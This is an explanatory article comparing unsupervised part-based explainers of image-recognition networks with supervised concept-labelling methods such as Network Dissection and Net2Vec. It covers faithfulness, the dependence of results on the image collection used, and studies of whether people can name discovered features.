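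The XNN team tested whether the explanations helped people. Non-experts' accuracy at telling five similar kinds of seagull apart rose from 56 to 72 per cent with XNN's visualisations. There was no improvement on four categories of breast cancer cells, because people without help soon did almost as well as the network. Learning to recognise seagulls isn't the same as understanding the network, so the team recommended asking people to predict what a network will do. In several of the team's studies, simple heatmaps had increased people's trust but had not improved these predictions, and had sometimes made them worse.

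No other group appears to have repeated the 2018 explainer experiments, but several have built networks with a similar design. Zhang (2019), in *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures*, lists the short version as a workshop paper at the AI conference AAAI-19.

*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) presents FLINT, which adds an interpreter network to the main network. In the principal experiments, the interpreter summarises one or two of the main network's hidden layers in 24 to 36 attributes. A linear classifier then predicts the main network's answer from these attributes. The training loss rewards agreement with that answer, reconstruction of the image, and the use of only a few attributes per image but many across the dataset. FLINT normally trains both networks together, but it can also interpret a fixed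 main network, as the 2018 explainer does.

With joint training, FLINT's interpreter predicted the same class as the main network for 93.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and 90.8 per cent of QuickDraw sketches. Both main networks were versions of ResNet-18, so FLINT extends the general approach to residual networks. However, its attributes don't have to be parts, and the main tests didn't compare them with landmarks. One attribute responded mainly to wheels on both cars and trucks, and the filter loss would discourage such a shared detector.

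In a survey, 20 people saw visualisations of ten attributes with descriptions that the researchers had written. They agreed with 77.5 per cent of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.7 per cent of the deliberately wrong ones. This shows that people could recognise the attributes, but the survey didn't test whether they would have named them the same way unprompted. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, because the two networks differ in their final layers. They propose letting the interpreter make the predictions itself. The explanation would then describe the network in use, but this gives up the original aim of explaining a CNN without replacing it.

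More recent methods build on large pretrained models. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (2024) maps the learned concepts to the input of an image generator, so people can see what each one represents. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts concepts automatically from a pretrained image encoder, uses CLIP to link them to images, and rebuilds the encoder's representation from them. Like the 2018 explainer, it treats being able to rebuild the representation as a reason to trust the explanation.

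Post-hoc concept bottleneck models attach a layer of concept scores to a fixed network and predict the category from those scores alone. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines the scores as faithful if they match, as closely as possible, the concepts present in the images, and concludes that accurate category predictions don't establish this. The 2018 explainer has to be faithful to the performer instead of the images. An explainer could locate every head correctly, and so be faithful to the images, even if the performer ignored heads.

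## How do unsupervised part explainers differ from supervised concept labelling?

Network Dissection and Net2Vec start with concepts that people have annotated in photographs and look for filters that match them. The explanatory graph and the explainer start with a network's activations and divide them into parts, which may never get names.

| | Supervised concept labelling | Unsupervised part explainers |
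|---|---|---|
| Source of the vocabulary | A list that people fixed beforehand | Patterns in the activations that fit the method's definition of a part |
| What the method decomposes | Nothing (Network Dissection), or a concept into weighted filters (Net2Vec) | One filter into parts (explanatory graph), or a whole layer into new filters (explainer) |
| What the score measures | Agreement with the labels | Steadiness of position relative to landmarks |
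| What the method leaves out | Anything without a label | Anything that has no steady place on the object |
| Who supplies the names | The annotators, in advance | Someone who looks at the results, or nobody |

Ghorbani and colleagues object to fixed concept lists because people may not think of the right concepts to test. Defining what counts as a part also limits what a method can find. A person could easily list a tiger's stripes as a concept, but the stripes repeat all over the animal, so the explainer's filter loss would treat them as texture rather than as a part.

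A filter can also do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. Suppose a filter responds to whichever of a cat's legs is easiest to see. It falls on a labelled leg in every photograph, so it could have a good IoU with "leg". But front and back legs are at different distances from the head, so its location instability would be high. A filter that always responds to the same small patch of the cat's side would have low location instability but a poor IoU, because the closest label, "torso", covers a much larger area. The two scores are therefore evidence of different things, and neither can be converted into the other.

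### One mixed filter, four methods

Suppose that a filter in the twelfth convolutional layer of VGG-16 responds to cats' heads and, more weakly, to cats' legs.

**Network Dissection** would compare the filter's strongest activations with every label in Broden. In an invented collection of 20,000 pixels, the mask covers 100 pixels (0.5 per cent), of which 60 are on cats' heads and 40 on their legs:

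| Concept | Pixels with this label | Pixels also in the mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Head | 720 | 60 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 800 | 40 | 0.05 |

All three concepts pass the cut-off of 0.04, but Bau and colleagues keep only the best match, so the output is "cat". That label is correct, but it doesn't show that the filter responds to two separate parts and ignores the rest of the animal. "Head" and "leg" score poorly because Broden uses each label for all species. If the leg responses were too weak to reach the threshold, the mask would cover only heads, but the output would probably still be "cat".

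**Net2Vec** would give the mixed filter, which responds to both heads and legs, a weight in each labelled concept's vector. The vector for "leg" might give it a weight of 1, and give −2 to another filter that responds only to heads. On a cat's head, both filters respond, so the sum is −1 and the output is 0.27, too low to count as a leg. On a leg, only the mixed filter responds, and the output is 0.73. Net2Vec can therefore use a mixed filter to find legs, but it doesn't describe the filter itself. Positive weights for both "head" and "leg" could mean that the filter mixes two parts, or that it detects something the parts share, such as fur.

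**The explanatory graph** would give the filter 20 nodes. Some would probably correspond to the head and others to the legs, and because the graph uses every positive activation, it could include the weaker leg responses. The output is a set of unnamed positions. The method would work less well on a cat curled up with its paws beside its face. The paws are out of their usual place, so the graph might assign their activations to a head node or to noise.

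The explainer would read all 512 feature maps in the layer and produce new ones, rather than split this filter. One of the new maps might represent cats' heads. There might be none for legs, since the filters in one of the explainers for birds were concentrated on the head, neck and torso. The leg activations would then have to pass through the ordinary track or disappear. The explainer also doesn't record which of its filters took over which activations from the original filter. It could help someone learn what information the layer contains, but not what this particular filter does.

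### Labels for training, naming and testing

The next table covers only the explanation methods, not the training of the CNNs they explain.

| Method | To build the explanation | To name the result | To test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | None, because it trains nothing | Broden's concept annotations | The same annotations, and people's judgements of the names |
| Net2Vec | Outlines or image-level labels for each concept | None beyond those | The same kinds of annotation, on other images |
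| Explanatory graph | Image categories and object boxes | Three annotated heads per category, to find heads | Part landmarks, annotated heads, and people's judgements of whether a node keeps to one part |
| Explainer | Image categories, and object boxes in the single-animal experiments | None, since the researchers assigned part names themselves | Part landmarks, and image categories for the classification error |

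The explanatory graph and the explainer learn without part annotations, but their main tests still require them. This still reduces annotation work, because a test needs only a few marked points per image, on far fewer images than training a part detector would. But researchers can check these methods only on images where someone has marked the parts. They could train an explainer on unannotated photographs of chairs or engines, for example, but would have to annotate some of them to find out whether each filter responds to only one part.

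People's judgements can replace landmarks, as they partly did for the explanatory graph, but collecting them still takes labour, and the result then depends on what the raters see as the same part.

### Colours, materials and scenes

Zhang and colleagues specified what their explainer separates and what it doesn't. They treated two of Broden's six categories, objects and parts, as patterns with a specific shape, and grouped the other four (scenes, textures, materials and colours) together as texture patterns. By Broden's counts, those four contain 558 of its 1,376 entries.

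The explainer sends any information that is not part-like to its ordinary track. This information can still reach the decoder, but the ordinary track does not separate colours, materials and noise from one another, so a user would see only that the track contributed to the result.

This is a serious gap when a network relies on the background. Network Dissection could identify the "snow" filter that helped VGG-16 recognise ski resorts, because snow is on its list of concepts. An explainer for the same network would probably leave the snow to the ordinary track, and its part maps could look sensible while missing the most important evidence.

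### When another set of photographs gives another name

Labelling methods have a different weakness in that their results depend on the annotated images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They ran Network Dissection twice on the same ResNet-18, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using ADE20k for one run and Pascal for the other. Both collections are part of Broden.

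Of the 123 labelled filters, 60 got very different names from the two collections. The table shows five examples, with the IoU in brackets.

| Filter | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Aeroplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | Television (0.086) |

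The first two differences are harmless, since potted plants are plants and aeroplanes stand on runways. The other three would give a reader quite different ideas of what the filter does. These three filters may be mixed, in which case both names could be partly right. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this, but found that the name from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other. That check isn't decisive, because a concept can also score badly when it is rare. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. If horses are similarly rare in ADE20k, "horse" was unlikely to get the top score there.

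Network Dissection normally uses all of Broden, so both names would have been available. The experiment still shows that a filter's name depends on what is in the photographs, and a third collection might produce yet another name.

Concept vectors were no more consistent. For 32 fairly common concepts, the TCAV vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, although the classifiers detected most of the concepts well. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". A simpler method predicts the network's answer from the concepts people have labelled in an image. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal.

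Ramaswamy and colleagues also questioned whether the network could have learned the concepts on the list. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that toilets and showers are easier to recognise than bathrooms. They tested this using average precision, adjusted for how common each category is. Bathrooms scored 43.3 per cent, toilets 39.9, showers 18.8 and bathtubs 11.1. The median was 37.5 per cent for all scenes and 7.6 per cent for all Broden concepts.

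The comparison favours the scenes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, whereas each concept had only a linear classifier on the features of a fixed network. Features that describe the whole image can also easily omit a toilet in the corner of a photograph. The figures are a good reason to check whether a network can detect a concept before using that concept in an explanation, but they don't prove that the network recognises bathrooms without detecting toilets.

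Unsupervised methods don't need a predefined list of concepts, but the parts an explainer learns still depend on the photographs used to train it. One could test this dependence by training two explainers for the same performer on different photographs of the same animal, then comparing their filters.

### Can people name what nobody labelled?

The typical risk of finding parts without labels is that people can't say what the parts are, or disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask independent raters to name the explainer's filters, but a group at Oregon State University ran such a study on XNN, the explanation module that reduces a layer to a few features.

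Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave five people a total of about 1,500 heat maps for photographs of 12 bird species from CUB200-2011. Each map showed which region of the bird had activated one of XNN's features, and the study included only the features that supplied 90 per cent of the positive evidence for the species. The participants didn't know which feature a map came from. They could sort the maps into any groups they liked, name the groups, and leave out maps that made no sense to them.

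For most species, the participants left out between 20 and 40 per cent of the maps. Some of the omitted maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or a piece of background, and others were clear but too unusual to form a group. The participants largely agreed on which maps to leave out, as most maps were named by all five or by none.

They also agreed fairly well on the groups. When each group could match only one of another person's groups, the matches covered 78 per cent of the maps that both people had named. This rose to 91 per cent when one group could match several smaller ones, as when one person's "wing" matched another's "open wing" and "body". They agreed less on the names. Within the one-to-one matches, only 57 per cent of the maps had equivalent names. The figure was 98 per cent when one name only had to include the other, a generous rule that accepts "wing" and "wing and eye"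 as compatible.

More worryingly, a feature's most common group covered only about half of its named maps on average, so a single name would have been wrong for the other half. This matters for the 2018 explainer because Zhang and colleagues gave each of its filters one part name. Their filters would probably do better on this test, since the filter loss pushes each one towards a single region and XNN has no such constraint. But low location instability doesn't show whether people would give a filter the same name in every photograph, so it can't replace the test.

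In the tests of ACE, people also recognised discovered concepts more easily than they named them. On average, the two most common names for a concept made up 77 per cent of the answers. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These answers differ on whether the concept is a whole object or a part, which a part explainer is supposed to determine, although Ghorbani and colleagues took such results as a sign of consistent meaning.

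*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) asked people to label discovered concepts from three images each, then asked others whether they agreed. The labels were generally accurate, but agreement was lower for dog breeds, where people disagreed about what kind of animal the highlighted fragments showed. A network may recognize a concept from a region that is too small for a person to identify.

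An explanation written in familiar words may still be hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 Mechanical Turk workers to mark which concepts were present in a photograph. The workers found 71.7 per cent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but 56.8 per cent when it had 32. With 8 concepts, they correctly predicted the network's choice among four scenes 64.8 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 60.0 per cent achieved by people who saw only example images. Most participants preferred explanations with at most 32 concepts. An unsupervised part explainer has hundreds of filters, so the same limit applies. Grouping the filters under "head", "neck" and "torso" makes the result readable but loses detail.

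### Discovering first and naming afterwards

Some methods look for concepts without labels and only afterwards match them to words. A poor word list can produce a bad name, but it can't prevent the method from finding the concept, and someone can correct the name later without repeating the discovery.

*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) named each concept by hand from the 20 images that fitted it best. It also tried GPT-4o, a model that handles both images and text, asking it to describe every image in detail and then propose a specific name for what they had in common. GPT-4o named one set of three bird concepts "Hummingbirds", "Birds" and "Hummingbirds". Either the model missed what distinguished the concepts, or the concepts hardly differed, and it is impossible to tell which from the names alone.

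A label can instead come from a fixed vocabulary, using a model that compares images with text, such as CLIP. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image representations to separate images that belong to a discovered concept from those that don't. It then runs the classifier on CLIP's representations of 20,000 common English words and picks the word with the highest score. Because the classifier learns from both groups of images, a word that fits all of them equally well, such as "photograph", should have no advantage.

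This labelling works less well for parts. If CLIP represents the whole photograph, a concept for cats' heads and one for whole cats will appear in much the same images, and both may be named "cat". Cropping each image to the active region would help, though a crop can remove the surroundings that make a part recognisable. A single common word also can't express "left front leg", whichever images are given to the classifier.

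A name can fail because the word is wrong or because the images it describes share no concept. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) separates these cases in its user study of directions from a sparse autoencoder. Participants see the 12 images that most strongly activate a direction, and rate from 1 to 5 whether the images share a concept and whether the assigned name describes it. If the images have nothing in common, participants can answer that the question about the name doesn't apply. Choosing a better name can help only when the images share a concept.

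### Which tasks suit each approach?

Labelling is the better choice for someone who already suspects a particular shortcut. A hospital worried about rulers in photographs of skin lesions can collect examples of rulers and test for them directly, which is far more reliable than counting on an unsupervised method to find them. Network Dissection also suits comparisons between networks, because it tests every network on the same images and the same list of concepts. In both cases, the annotated images should resemble the network's training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend.

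The explanatory graph suits a user who wants to locate a part but can annotate only a few examples. Zhang and colleagues needed three annotated heads per category, and the same nodes can be used for other parts. The explainer is useful when nobody may alter the performer, the photographs show single objects with a fairly regular layout, and the aim is to find regions that might matter. A user still has to check its candidate filters by covering the part in the photograph and watching the performer's output.

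When images have no established vocabulary, such as those from a new kind of microscope, it makes more sense to discover parts first and name them afterwards than to use a list of concepts from everyday photographs. A specialist should supply or at least check the names, since a model trained on ordinary captions may not produce the right terms.

When both shape and texture matter, researchers could run Network Dissection on the explainer's ordinary track. This would attach names such as "snow" or "fur" to some of the information that the part filters leave out, but only for textures on Network Dissection's list of concepts.
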